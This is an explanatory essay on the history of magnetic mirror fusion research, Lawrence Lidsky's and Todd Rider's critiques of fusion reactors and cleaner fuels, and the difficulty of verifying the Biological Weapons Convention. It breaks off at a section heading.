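Here E is the energy of the ions that beams inject to heat and refuel the plasma. With 100 keV beams and a mirror ratio R of 10, the gain is about 1.3. Raising the ratio to 100, which would be extremely hard, only doubles the gain. Density does not appear in the formula, because a denser plasma produces more fusion but also loses particles faster, and the two effects cancel. Size doesn't appear either, so building a larger simple mirror would not raise its gain. Tokamak researchers, by contrast, could respond to a disappointing result by building a larger machine, since on one rule of thumb from the 1980s a tokamak's confinement time grew with the cube of its size.

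A more immediate problem with early mirrors was that the field lines bulge outwards between the ends, and a plasma on such lines tends to push through them sideways and hit the wall within microseconds. In the early 1960s Mikhail Ioffe's group in Moscow solved this by adding current-carrying bars, which made the field stronger in every direction away from the centre. American designers later got a similar effect from magnets shaped like the seam of a baseball or like two interlocking Cs. But these magnets made a high mirror ratio hard to achieve. Forest's chart of American mirrors up to 1986 shows a ratio of about 2, for which the trapped fraction is only 71%.

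The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had worked on mirrors since it opened in 1952, and in the mid-1970s it got its best result up to then with its 2XIIB machine. By 1976 the ions had an energy of about 10 keV, and the plasma's pressure roughly equalled that of the magnetic field. The ratio of these pressures, called beta, was about 5% in the best tokamaks ten years later. The electrons stayed fairly cool, but the ions escaped at about the rate that collisions alone would cause. This supported the theory, but it also supported a calculation that ruled out a simple mirror as a power plant.

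### The tandem mirror

Gennady Dimov in Novosibirsk in 1976, and Kenneth Fowler and Grant Logan at Livermore in 1977, proposed a way around the limit called the tandem mirror. Electrons are much lighter than ions, so collisions knock them into the loss cone sooner. As they leave, the plasma becomes positively charged, until the charge is strong enough to hold back most of the remaining electrons. A denser plasma settles at a higher voltage than a thinner one connected to it. A tandem mirror therefore has a small, dense mirror plasma, or plug, at each end of a long central tube. Most ions in the tube lack the energy to overcome the plug's higher voltage and escape.

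The plugs still leak, and beams have to keep refilling them. But the same two plugs can serve a longer tube, so a designer can raise the gain by adding length.

According to Forest's formulas, a plug increases the confinement time in the tube by a factor of x·eˣ relative to a simple mirror, where x is the height of the voltage hill divided by the ion temperature in the tube. The height is the plug's electron temperature times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the plug's density to the tube's. If the plug is ten times as dense as the tube and all the temperatures are equal, x is ln 10, or 2.3, and ions stay 23 times as long. If the plug's electrons are twice as hot, x is 4.6 and they stay 460 times as long.

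Hot electrons in the plug were therefore very useful, but electrons move easily between the plug and the tube and share their heat. In 1979 David Baldwin and Logan suggested a thermal barrier, a dip in the voltage between the two regions. Electrons from the tube cannot easily cross the dip, so microwaves can heat the plug's electrons without heating the tube's as well. The dip also attracts ions, which fill it up unless something keeps removing them. Mirrors had originally appealed to researchers because they were straight tubes with a coil at each end, but a tandem with thermal barriers needed extra magnetic cells, microwaves, and beams that entered at a carefully chosen angle, all working at once.

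Livermore built the Tandem Mirror Experiment (TMX) for $11 million. By 1980 it had shown that the plugs held ions in the tube, as a smaller Japanese machine had shown a year earlier, but an instability in the plugs limited how well they worked. An upgraded version, TMX-U, used angled beams to suppress the instability, and it produced thermal barriers. Stray gas then caused losses, because a fast ion can take an electron from a gas atom, become neutral, and fly out through the field. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion* (1986) recorded that TMX-U's barriers worked only up to a third of the density in the original design.

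### The Mirror Fusion Test Facility

Livermore began building the Mirror Fusion Test Facility in 1977 as a large single mirror. Physics Today's *A tandem mirror in place at MFTF* (1981) reported that after TMX's success the project expanded into a tandem, MFTF-B. The decision to expand came about two years before TMX-U published its first results. MFTF-B had a vacuum vessel 58 metres long and the largest set of superconducting magnets in the world, including two end magnets of 375 tons each.

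Part of the motive was to give the tokamak a competitor. Edwin Kintner, a senior fusion official in the Department of Energy, later said he had wanted "these tokamak guys to have to look over their shoulders". Fowler, who directed the mirror programme, called building big machines a mixture of "lead times, resources, prudence and gambling". Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* quotes both remarks from a 1987 article in *Science*.

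Sources give several figures for the cost:

- $372 million is the figure in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*, which calls the facility the laboratory's largest construction project up to then. The *Science* article used it in its title, *Fusion's $372-million mothball* (1987).
- $350 million is what Representative Pete Stark of California told a House hearing in February 1986 that the country had invested over eight years. Beautiful Public Data converts this to $965 million in recent dollars, which is where the description "nearly a billion" comes from.
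- $246 million appears in The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, three years after the closure, with no explanation of what it includes.

Funding began to run short in 1984. The Reagan administration requested $483 million for magnetic fusion in fiscal 1985, and Congress cut $43 million from the request. *Congress cuts magnetic fusion budget, so DOE orders cutbacks* (1984) reported the House Appropriations Committee's complaint that fusion was at an earlier stage than people had predicted ten years before, and that commercial use was still 40 to 50 years away. The committee objected to the time and money involved, whereas Lawrence Lidsky had argued in 1983 that a working reactor would not be worth having. The Department of Energy took $15 million from MFTF-B's operating budget and expected to complete the machine a year or two late. After further cuts in fiscal 1986 and 1987, total funding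 had fallen from $468 million in 1984 to $346 million in 1987, which the advisory board's panel estimated was a 38% cut after inflation.

By February 1986, MFTF-B's magnets, vacuum vessel, cooling and control systems had all passed their tests at design specifications. About 300 people came to the dedication, and the energy secretary, John Herrington, sent a letter congratulating them and regretting that "budget pressures dictate that we must put it into standby". The Department of Energy also closed TMX-U. Workers later took parts of MFTF-B for other projects, and the laboratory scrapped the rest in 1998.

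### What the 1986 review found

The Energy Research Advisory Board's panel reported in November 1986, nine months after the closure, so it was commenting on others' decision. Congress required such a review every three years. The panel called the deferral of MFTF-B "difficult, though necessary" and attributed it to budget cuts. It noted that the mirror had gone from a main line of the programme to a supporting one.

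The panel did not conclude that mirrors could not work. The appendix to its report describes the tandem mirror as "a promising alternative" to ring-shaped reactors and lists TMX-U's thermal barriers among the programme's achievements. The panel wanted selected alternatives to the tokamak to continue and warned that further cuts would endanger key areas of research. The board that oversaw the panel worried that an international tokamak project might commit everyone to the tokamak too early. A year later, the Office of Technology Assessment still thought the strengths and weaknesses of the competing designs "need further study", as quoted in *The Fusion Energy Program*, a later report for Congress.

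The tokamak did have a large lead. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton had reached ion temperatures of 20 keV and about a quarter of the conditions for breakeven. In its appendix, the panel expected the reactor to reach the equivalent of breakeven in 1987. It never did, and its best deuterium–tritium experiments, in 1994, had a gain of a little under 0.3, but it was still far ahead of any tandem mirror. The panel also recommended building the Compact Ignition Tokamak for about $360 million, roughly what MFTF-B had cost, but the new tokamak was never built.

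The mirror researchers thought the department was giving up just before the decisive test. *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)* (Karpenko, 1985) described the machine as a step of more than a factor of ten beyond earlier mirrors, with performance close to scientific breakeven once it began operating in 1988. In 1983, the project had expected it to start in 1986. The magnets were already at the scale a reactor would need, and the beams could run for 30 seconds. In 1984 Alvin Trivelpiece, the department's head of energy research, had said of the big fusion machines that it would be "folly not to exploit" what they could teach.

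The department had to close something because of its budget, and it chose the mirror because the tokamak was ahead. The Scientist's report that the department mothballed the facility "in favor of more promising tokamak designs" is accurate but incomplete. The physics evidence supported only a ranking, since it showed that simple mirrors could not produce much gain and that tandem mirrors were behind tokamaks. It did not establish whether a large tandem could approach breakeven, which MFTF-B was built to test.

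There were good reasons to doubt that it would succeed, since it required extrapolating by a factor of ten from a machine whose barriers had reached a third of their design density. But the construction money was already spent, so the remaining question was whether the results would justify the cost of running the experiments. Even a failure would have been useful, because it would have given the programme a physics reason to stop. Without the experiments, mirror supporters could continue to say that nobody had tried.

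### The Gas Dynamic Trap

Mirror research continued abroad. In Japan, physicists working on the tandem mirror Gamma 10 showed that they could suppress turbulence by making neighbouring layers of plasma rotate at different speeds. The more influential work was on the Gas Dynamic Trap, a machine at the Budker Institute in Novosibirsk.

In 1979, Vladimir Mirnov and Dmitri Ryutov proposed accepting that the loss cone would always be full and letting the plasma leak out like gas through a small hole. If the plasma is dense enough and the machine long enough, the leak time is proportional to the machine's length multiplied by its mirror ratio. The Novosibirsk trap is 7 metres long, and its field rises from 0.35 tesla in the middle to 12 tesla at the ends, for a mirror ratio of about 35. Beams add a second population of much faster ions, which produce most of the fusion reactions.

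The trap's coils are plain circles, which earlier designers had mostly avoided because of the sideways instability. The Novosibirsk group controlled it in two ways. The field lines spread out beyond each mirror and curve in the favourable direction, which steadies the plasma inside. Voltages applied at the edge make the outer plasma rotate, so a disturbance cannot grow straight outwards. The trap has reached a beta of 60% with these methods.

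Its electron temperatures attracted even more attention. Fast ions lose energy mainly by dragging against electrons, and the drag weakens as the electrons get hotter. Raising the electron temperature from 0.1 to 1 keV makes a fast ion's energy last about 30 times as long. Many physicists had expected the open ends to keep a mirror's electrons cold. The Novosibirsk group used microwave heating to get close to 1 keV in 2015, though the rotation method worked less well in those experiments. In 2018, after redesigning the voltage arrangement, they reported a stable plasma at 0.4 keV.

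### New magnets and WHAM

The other change was stronger magnets. Physicists discovered the first high-temperature superconductors in 1986, the year MFTF-B closed. Decades later, manufacturers could make them into long tapes, and coils wound from the tape can produce about twice the field of earlier superconducting magnets. *Towards continuum gyrokinetic study of high-field mirrors* (2023) explains that a stronger field gives a mirror a smaller loss cone.

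The Wisconsin HTS Axisymmetric Mirror (WHAM) combines high-temperature superconducting magnets with circular coils and the plasma rotation used at Novosibirsk. The University of Wisconsin–Madison and Realta Fusion jointly run it, and it produced its first plasma in July 2024. It has two 17-tesla magnets 2 metres apart and can run at a mirror ratio of up to about 70, at which the trapped fraction is over 99%. *First Results from WHAM and the Realta Fusion Tandem Mirror Development Path*, by Forest, Anderson and colleagues, reports that the magnets held full field for 78 days during the first set of experiments.

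The plasma results are more modest. The team saw the sideways instabilities it had expected, and reduced them by applying voltages at the ends. In *First implementation of AXUV-based analysis and macro-instability diagnostics on WHAM*, Shih, Endrizzi and colleagues (2025) tracked the plasma's movement and swelling with a row of 20 light sensors. The plasma moved less and stored more energy as the voltage on the end plates increased. In the first experiments, ion beams could not sustain the plasma on their own because stray gas neutralised the fast ions, as it had in TMX-U. *Overview of recent plasma experiments in WHAM*, by Yakovlev, Anderson and colleagues, reports that after the team baked the vessel and added titanium pumps, the beams alone could sustain the plasma at densities of up to 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre.

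Electron temperature is still the weak point. *Application of the Portable Diagnostic Package to the Wisconsin HTS Axisymmetric Mirror* (Fujii, Endrizzi and colleagues, 2025) reported the first direct measurements, which were 0.018 keV in one set of plasmas and 0.075 keV in another. The team had chosen these plasmas for ease of measurement, not performance. But in August 2026 Forest still put WHAM's electrons below 0.1 keV, and attributed this to radiation from heavy impurities. By Forest's rule, the electron temperature must reach roughly a fifteenth of the beam energy before collisions between ions, rather than drag, set the limit. That is about 1.7 keV for WHAM's 25 keV beams and nearly 7 keV for the 100 keV beams of a breakeven machine.

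| Machine | Mirror ratio | Ion energy | Electron temperature | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2XIIB (1976) | about 2 | about 10 keV | low | about 100% |
| Gas Dynamic Trap | about 35 | about 10 keV (fast ions) | 0.25 to 0.9 keV | up to 60% |
| WHAM (August 2026) | 20 to 70 | 1 to 2 keV | under 0.1 keV | about 10% |

WHAM's ion energy and beta are still well below those of a machine from fifty years ago. However, WHAM has been running for only two years, and it is designed to combine a high mirror ratio with simple coils, which is harder than what the older machine did.

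In June 2026 the team also installed a converter at one end of WHAM to turn the energy of escaping particles directly into electricity. It drew several amps at around 100 volts. Forest later gave a preliminary peak efficiency of 34%, compared with 48% on TMX in the 1980s. Sutherland, who works for Realta, says this was not net electricity, since most of the recovered energy had come from the heaters. If the method works at scale, a mirror plant could run at a lower gain than other designs, because it would recycle much of its heating power.

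### What has changed since 1986

The Gas Dynamic Trap showed that a mirror can be stable at high pressure without the complicated magnets used in MFTF-B, and that electrons can get hot even though the ends are open. WHAM has shown that very strong, steady magnets work on a real plasma device. Both results weaken the 1986 engineering case against mirrors.

The limit on simple mirrors still holds, and the people behind the revival design around it. Realta's next machine, Anvil, would be a simple mirror aimed at a gain of about 1. The company would then use the same design for the plugs of a tandem called Hammir. In the team's computer models, Hammir produces 175 megawatts of fusion power at a gain above 5 without thermal barriers, the most troublesome part of the 1980s tandems. No experiment has confirmed this, and nobody has run any tandem mirror near breakeven. Yakovlev and colleagues describe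 small-scale instabilities, driven by the absence of particles in the loss cone, as a long-standing challenge that much of WHAM's programme has yet to address.

Commercial plans have advanced further than the physics. In September 2026, Realta Fusion (2026) announced that it would explore building a 200-megawatt power plant in Wisconsin with a local utility. Investors had put about $60 million into the company by late 2025, far less than the government spent on MFTF-B, even before adjusting for inflation.

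The stellarator had a similar recovery. Like a tokamak, it confines plasma in a ring, but it twists the magnetic field with specially shaped coils instead of a current driven through the plasma. Lyman Spitzer invented it at Princeton in 1951, and for years Princeton's stellarators leaked plasma much faster than theory had predicted. In 1969 British physicists took a laser to Moscow and confirmed that the plasma in a Soviet tokamak was as hot as its builders said, and within about a year Princeton had converted its largest stellarator into a tokamak. Other groups kept working on stellarators, and from the 1980s they used computers to search for coil shapes that would stop particles drifting out. The German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X, which started up in 2015, has 50 twisted coils designed this way. Its physicists are still studying how well it holds fast ions, and *Role of the radial electric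 field in the confinement of energetic ions* (2026) found that losses fall as the electric field across the plasma gets stronger. One group now wants to combine the stellarator with the magnetic mirror, and *Stellarators Linking Axisymmetric Mirrors Part 1* (2026) deals with the coils such a machine would need.

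## Lawrence Lidsky's case against the fusion reactor, 1983

Lawrence Lidsky objected to the main fusion programme even though he thought it might well succeed. He was a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had worked on fusion for about 20 years, and was associate director of MIT's Plasma Fusion Center. In October 1983 the magazine *Technology Review* published his article "The Trouble with Fusion". He granted that physicists might get deuterium–tritium fuel to burn, which would be "a scientific triumph", but wrote that "even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it". A writer for ThinkProgress, who was an MIT student at the time, remembers the magazine's cover quoting this conclusion.

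### From neutrons to an unwanted reactor

Lidsky's argument starts from the neutrons, which carry 80% of the energy of deuterium–tritium fusion, at 14 MeV each. Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton fusion physicist who made similar criticisms in 2016, explains that these neutrons knock atoms out of position in the surrounding metal and make it swell. The neutrons also make the metal radioactive.

The reactor therefore needs thick layers around the plasma. *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey, 1999), a reply to several critics by a fusion engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives Lidsky's dimensions. The plasma needs a radius of 2 to 3 metres to sustain itself, and engineering limits keep the inner wall at about 3 metres even if the physics improves. Outside the wall are a blanket of 0.5 to 1 metre, which captures the neutrons' energy and breeds tritium from lithium,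 a shield of the same thickness, and a metre of magnets. The total radius is at least 5 metres, and a tokamak has to bend this thick tube into a ring.

Getting the energy out is the next difficulty. A fission reactor holds its fuel in thousands of thin rods with coolant flowing between them, so the heat has a large surface to cross. In a fusion reactor everything has to pass through a single wall. If a tube of plasma has radius r and produces power p per cubic metre, the load on each square metre of wall is

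w = p × r / 2

If the wall can bear only a limited load, a wider tube needs a weaker plasma, so enlarging the reactor lowers its power density. Lidsky calculated that, at equal rates of heat transfer, the inner wall would face ten times the neutron flux that fuel faces in a fission reactor. Stacey disputed how serious this was, but agreed that a fusion reactor needs about ten times the volume of a fission reactor to produce the same nuclear power.

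Lidsky also pointed out that the plasma in such a reactor would be among the hottest places on earth, while the magnets would be near the lowest possible temperature. The result would be "a large, complex, expensive, and unreliable source of power". Utilities could already buy fission plants, so he thought a new source had to be significantly better than existing ones. He wanted the programme to work on fuels that release few or no neutrons, which he called a high-risk, high-gain area of physics.

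Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. The energy of the neutrons is a fact of nuclear physics. The 5-metre figure depended on what people knew about tokamaks and steel in 1983. The inference from size and complexity to cost is the weakest part, because nobody had built a fusion plant and priced its electricity.

### What Lidsky did next

Lidsky left fusion research but stayed at MIT, where he argued for small fission reactors cooled by helium gas. Their fuel is grains of uranium in ceramic coatings that hold in the radioactive products even at very high temperatures. If the coolant fails, heat escapes through the reactor walls before the fuel gets hot enough to break down. To achieve this, designers accept a power density of about 3 megawatts per cubic metre, compared with roughly 100 in an ordinary water-cooled reactor. So Lidsky can't have thought low power density was fatal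 in itself. It made the gas-cooled reactor simpler and safer, whereas he thought that in fusion it came with extra complexity. His preferred reactor has also been slow to reach commercial use. China's first commercial plant with small reactors of this type didn't enter service until December 2023.

Colleagues disagreed with Lidsky but did not exclude him. The Office of Technology Assessment later included him in a workshop on fusion research with the heads of the main American fusion laboratories, one of whom directed the centre he had helped to run. Stacey wrote that Lidsky's article drew wide attention partly because of MIT's prestige. He called Lidsky's remark about temperatures disingenuous, since the plasma is a thin gas in a vacuum and the solid parts of the reactor would be cooler than fission fuel. Opponents of nuclear power were more welcoming. Fifth Estate's *Fusion Power* cited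 Lidsky in an attack on both fusion and fission, though he supported fission.

The Department of Energy did not take his advice and kept the tokamak and deuterium–tritium fuel at the centre of its fusion programme, even as the fusion budget shrank.

### Rider's limit on cleaner fuels

Todd Rider, one of Lidsky's doctoral students, tested Lidsky's proposal to use cleaner fuels. The most popular of these is a mixture of hydrogen and boron. A proton and a boron-11 nucleus fuse into three alpha particles and release 8.7 MeV. *Revisiting p-11B Fusion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that side reactions produce neutrons only about once in 100,000 reactions. But the ions need a temperature of several hundred keV, compared with about 20 keV for deuterium–tritium.

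At such temperatures the electrons cause most of the trouble. A plasma needs them because positive ions alone repel each other too strongly to pack densely. The ions heat the electrons by colliding with them, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off an X-ray, which escapes. This radiation, called bremsstrahlung, grows with the square of the nucleus's charge, which is 1 for hydrogen but 5 for boron.

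Rider (1995), in *A general critique of inertial-electrostatic confinement fusion systems*, calculated how much power this radiation carries away. He set the ions at 300 keV and found that the electrons radiate as much power as they gain from the ions when their temperature is 138 keV. At that temperature, the plasma radiates 1.74 times the fusion power. Synchrotron radiation, which electrons emit as they circle in a magnetic field, was a smaller loss in the device he studied, where the plasma keeps most of the field out of its interior.

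This ratio hardly depends on the machine. Fusion and bremsstrahlung both come from collisions between pairs of particles, so both grow with the square of the density, and the density cancels out of the ratio, as do the size and shape of the plasma. A larger reactor with perfect confinement would have the same problem.

An obvious response is to keep the electrons artificially cold, or to hold the ions at the best energy for fusing. But ions share out their energy 100 to 1,000 times faster than they fuse, so something must continually take energy from the particles that have too much and return it to those with too little. Rider credited the idea of plasmas far from equilibrium to a 1982 article by Lidsky, who supervised his thesis on this problem, *Fundamental limitations on plasma fusion systems not in thermodynamic equilibrium* (1995). In an article with the same title, Rider (1997) calculated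 the least power this transfer of energy would need. The last column below gives his results for cold electrons.

| Fuel | Radiation ÷ fusion power (Rider, 1995) | The same (Rider, 2023) | Recirculated power ÷ fusion power (Rider, 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuterium–tritium | 0.008 | 0.007 | not given |
| Deuterium–helium-3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| Helium-3–helium-3 | 1.42 | 1.39 | 6.2 |
| Proton–boron-11 | 1.74 | 1.19 | 33 |
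| Proton–lithium-6 | 5.36 | 4.81 | 320 |

With proton–boron fuel, keeping the electrons cold enough to cut the radiation to half of the fusion power would require moving 33 times the fusion power from electrons to ions. The other half of the fusion power would have to cover the losses in that transfer, so to break even, the equipment could waste no more than about 1.5% of the power it moved. Removing only the slowest electrons, which cause most of the problem, would require moving even more, 52 times the fusion power.

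### The assumptions, and who attacked them

Most of Rider's assumptions favour the reactor. He ignored instabilities and leaks, and assumed that the operator could use all the fusion energy and that the electrons gained heat only from the fuel ions. A real machine would do worse on each count. But a reactor might avoid his conclusion if some of his other assumptions didn't hold. He took the plasma to be transparent to X-rays and much the same in every direction, and he assumed that nobody had a very efficient way to recirculate energy. He also had to use the reaction rates then available, which for the 1997 article came from a 1979 compilation.

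The reaction rates were the first of these to give way. Ochs, Kolmes and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Feasibility of Economical Proton-Boron 11 Fusion via Alpha Channeling*, describe how new measurements, together with a better account of how alpha particles push protons to higher energies, raised the estimated fusion power to about 3% above the radiation. That makes a self-sustaining plasma possible in principle, but only just. The time for which it must hold its energy is

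τ = U / (P_F − P_B)

where U is the plasma's energy, P_F the fusion power and P_B the radiated power. With no radiation, a plasma at the density planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, would need about 16 seconds. With a margin of only 3% it needs about 540. The best tokamaks have managed about one second. Ochs and colleagues propose using waves to pass energy from the alpha particles directly to the protons, which in their model shortens the required time by up to a factor of 6.9, to roughly 80 seconds.

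More recent papers have also found some margin within Rider's limit. *Assessing Proton-Boron Fusion Feasibility under non-Thermal Equilibrium Conditions* (2024) found that with newer data and electrons near 140 keV, radiation stays below the fusion power. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in January 2026, although they assumed that all the fusion energy goes to the ions and counted only bremsstrahlung losses. They also show that the result is fragile, because measurements of the reaction's main peak are uncertain by about 10%, which shifts the reaction rate by 3 to 5%. That shift is at least as large as the margin Ochs and colleagues were working with.

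In *Is There a Better Route to Fusion?*, a talk at Livermore, Rider (2023) lowered his own ratio to 1.19, still above 1. He listed possible ways around the problem, such as aligning the spins of the nuclei, which raises the fusion rate of most fuels by about half. If that worked for proton–boron fuel, the ratio would fall to about 0.8, but he wanted better evidence that the spins would stay aligned. He opened the talk with a story Mark Twain told about his days as a miner. Twain, not foreseeing the cyanide process, had declared that nobody would ever extract the gold from an ore whose "intractable and impersuadable base-metal shell" held it tight.

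Rider's calculation was much stronger evidence than a list of failed proton–boron experiments would have been. Supporters could have blamed each failed experiment on a poor machine or too little money, but the calculation applies to machines that nobody has built. Supporters could also see from it what they would have to change, and they changed it. Because the calculation rested on measured reaction rates, better measurements could overturn its conclusion without revealing any mistake in its logic. It was still useful then, since the same power balance shows how small a margin the new numbers leave.

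Researchers are still working on these fuels. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) discusses schemes that fire lasers or particle beams at boron targets instead of heating a plasma evenly. A hydrogen–boron research fund from the Chinese energy company ENN helped pay for *Bypassing the Nanoampere Limit* (2026), a study of how the reaction behaves at very low energies.

### The fusion community's reply on cost

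Stacey thought Lidsky's dimensions were out of date. Better control of tokamak plasmas had cut the necessary plasma radius to a metre or less, and the total to 3 or 4 metres. A stainless steel inner wall would need replacing about once a year, but new alloys were expected to last much longer, and parts more than half a metre from the plasma would last as long as the plant. On complexity, he pointed to the 1,500 person-years of engineering already spent on ITER's design, and to the modern jet airliner, which would have looked unworkable fifty years earlier.

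He also used the argument against Lidsky's preferred fuels. They would produce 50 to 100 times less power per cubic metre at the same plasma pressure. Because they release almost all their energy as charged particles and radiation, up to 100% of it would reach the inner wall as heat, compared with 20% for deuterium–tritium. This is a strong reply, and together with Rider's work it makes Lidsky's alternative look less promising than the programme he criticised.

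However, Stacey conceded much of the argument about cost. He projected that in the middle of this century fusion electricity would cost about 50% more than electricity from advanced fission plants, 25% more than coal and twice as much as gas, before any carbon tax. That is close to what Lidsky had said. Other critics put the gap higher. In 1997 Robert Hirsch, a former head of the federal fusion programme, and two colleagues cited an estimate that the core of a fusion reactor would cost 30 times as much as a fission core. Stacey doubted the comparison and replied that the core is usually less than 10% of the direct cost of a fission plant. But if the core is 10% of the cost, making it 30 times as expensive nearly quadruples the cost of the plant, and even at 5% the plant's cost more than doubles. Issues in Science and Technology's *Fusion Research* uses the mass of materials as a rough guide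 to cost and also finds that tokamaks compare poorly with fission.

### The companies' case

Private companies say that stronger magnets have changed the economics. At a fixed ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, doubling the magnetic field gives 16 times as much fusion power per cubic metre. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. A letter in Inference estimates that SPARC has about a twenty-fifth of ITER's volume and mass, and infers that it should cost about a twenty-fifth as much.

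This answers Lidsky on size but makes the wall problem he raised worse. By the formula above, a plasma with 16 times the power density and half the radius puts eight times the load on each square metre of wall. The newsletter Commercial Fusion describes a recent analysis suggesting that the inner wall may last only about a tenth as long as designers had assumed, and that current materials may limit the neutron load to around 2 megawatts per square metre. A plant that produces 1,200 megawatts of electricity at one-third efficiency releases about 2,900 megawatts in neutrons, so at that limit it would need more than 1,400 square metres of wall. Stacey estimated 600 square metres for a plant of that output with ordinary steel, and as little as 40 with advanced materials.

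The companies' recent milestones are mostly about physics, construction and money:

- In June 2025 Google agreed to buy 200 megawatts from a plant that Commonwealth plans to build in Virginia in the early 2030s. Two months later the company announced that it had raised $863 million. It now expects SPARC to start in 2027, two years later than first planned.
- Helion began work in July 2025 on a plant in Washington state that is due to supply Microsoft from 2028. In February 2026 it said its prototype had reached 150 million degrees and had fused deuterium and tritium.
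- TAE Technologies, which has long aimed to burn proton–boron fuel, agreed in December 2025 to merge with Trump Media.

None of these companies has shown how long a wall lasts, how often a plant would have to shut down for repairs, or what its electricity would cost. The best deuterium–tritium result in any tokamak, which the Belfer Center at Harvard dates to late 2023, was 69.3 megajoules of heat (about 19 kilowatt-hours) over six seconds at the Joint European Torus in Britain.

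The purchase agreements come closest to contradicting Lidsky, who said that no one would want the reactor. Technology companies now want steady, carbon-free power for their data centres and may pay extra for it, which few utilities would have done in 1983. But Google has also invested in Commonwealth, the price is not public, and agreeing to buy power from an unbuilt plant is much less risky than paying to build one. A utility ordering a second plant after running the first for several years would be better evidence.

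## Verifying the ban on biological weapons, 1969 to the present

Lidsky judged the fusion reactor by what an electricity company would want to buy. The United States applied a similar test in July 2001, when it rejected a plan for inspecting the world's biological laboratories and factories after more than six years of negotiation. It did so partly because inspectors could not reliably detect cheating. Supporters of the plan acknowledged this limitation but still wanted the inspections.

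### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and backed a British proposal for an international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it has no system of inspection. Western officials doubted that inspectors could find such weapons or that a country with a nuclear arsenal had much use for them, so an unverified ban seemed to have little downside. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

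The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. By then inspectors were also uncovering a programme in Iraq.

### Why inspectors struggle

The convention defines what it bans by purpose. A country may keep microbes and toxins only of types and in quantities that it can justify for peaceful uses, such as making vaccines. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that this wording extends the ban to organisms nobody has yet discovered. But it also means that an inspector has to work out what a piece of equipment is for, because the same fermenter can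 grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

The small quantities needed make verification harder. Kenneth Ward, a former deputy head of the American delegation, set out the American case in *The BWC Protocol* (2004). He wrote that a few kilograms of agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that the equipment to produce it might fit in a single room. A government doesn't need a stockpile either, because microbes multiply quickly. If a bacterium divides every half hour, one gram becomes about a tonne in ten hours. Real cultures run short of food and space, so Ward's estimate was days, but a government could still wait until it wanted the weapon and then take over a legitimate factory to make it.

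Evidence can disappear about as fast, because vaccine makers routinely sterilise their vessels between batches, and a freshly sterilised plant looks much the same whatever it was growing. Samples might still reveal traces of a dangerous organism, but a laboratory working on a vaccine against it has an innocent reason to handle it.

During the negotiations, Russia proposed setting a threshold quantity for each organism and presuming that any facility holding less was complying. This would have given inspectors something to measure, but a country could have stayed below the thresholds and grown more later. Ward suspected that Russia wanted legal "safe harbors" for work it was still doing.

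Iraq is the best test of what inspectors can do against a government that is hiding something. United Nations inspectors first visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, and Iraq later described the plant as an animal feed factory. The inspectors found no weapons there and built their case largely on paperwork showing that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Inspection worked, but it took four years and required a defeated country to grant far more access than any state would accept in an ordinary treaty.

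### What the VEREX experts concluded

At a review conference in 1991, several governments wanted to negotiate a verification system. The United States blocked this but agreed to a technical study, known as VEREX. Government scientists met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Some could be carried out without entering a site, such as national declarations, satellite images, and monitoring of scientific publications and equipment trade. Others would require access to the site, such as interviews, audits of records, sampling, medical examinations of staff, and permanent monitoring.

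The experts assessed the quality of the information each measure would produce, its cost, and its effect on research and commercial secrets. They also asked whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work and resolve doubts about a country's compliance. They concluded that no single measure could do this conclusively, but that combinations were more promising because one measure can show where to apply another. For example, a visitor can use a declaration to learn what ought to be in a building, and an audit can reveal whether the nutrients bought match the vaccine sold. The experts judged that some measures would strengthen the convention by making countries' activities more transparent. But their ratings were qualitative and did not include an estimate of how often any combination would detect cheating.

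Ward called these results "vague and inconclusive". Barbara Rosenberg, in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, called them positive. She chaired the biological weapons working group of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for inspections. Both descriptions are defensible, because the experts had found ways to learn more about what countries were doing but no way to establish that a country was complying.

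### The draft protocol

The Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought that more openness could still deter violations. In 1994 the treaty's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition, or protocol, and talks began the next year. In March 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a compromise text with three main elements:

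- Declarations. Each country would list its most relevant sites, including vaccine plants and the larger biodefence facilities, which study how to protect people against these weapons.
- Visits. Inspectors would visit some declared sites at random and others to resolve questions. They would give at least two weeks' notice and take no samples, and the host government would control what they saw.
- Investigations. A member could demand an inspection of any suspicious site, declared or not. It would go ahead if half of the voting members of an executive council agreed.

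Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, made the supporters' best argument for this system. He reasoned that a government would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate factory, which provides cover for its purchases and staff. If the factory might receive a random visit, the government could not be sure of keeping the secret. It could move the work to an undeclared site, but it would have to hide everything there, because just having the equipment would be a violation. Anyone who discovered the site could ask for an investigation.

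MacEachin's argument does not depend on inspectors finding a weapon. Shortly before the American decision, Rosenberg explained in *Allergic Reaction* that the visits were meant to raise or remove suspicions, so that intelligence agencies would know where to look.

### The American objections

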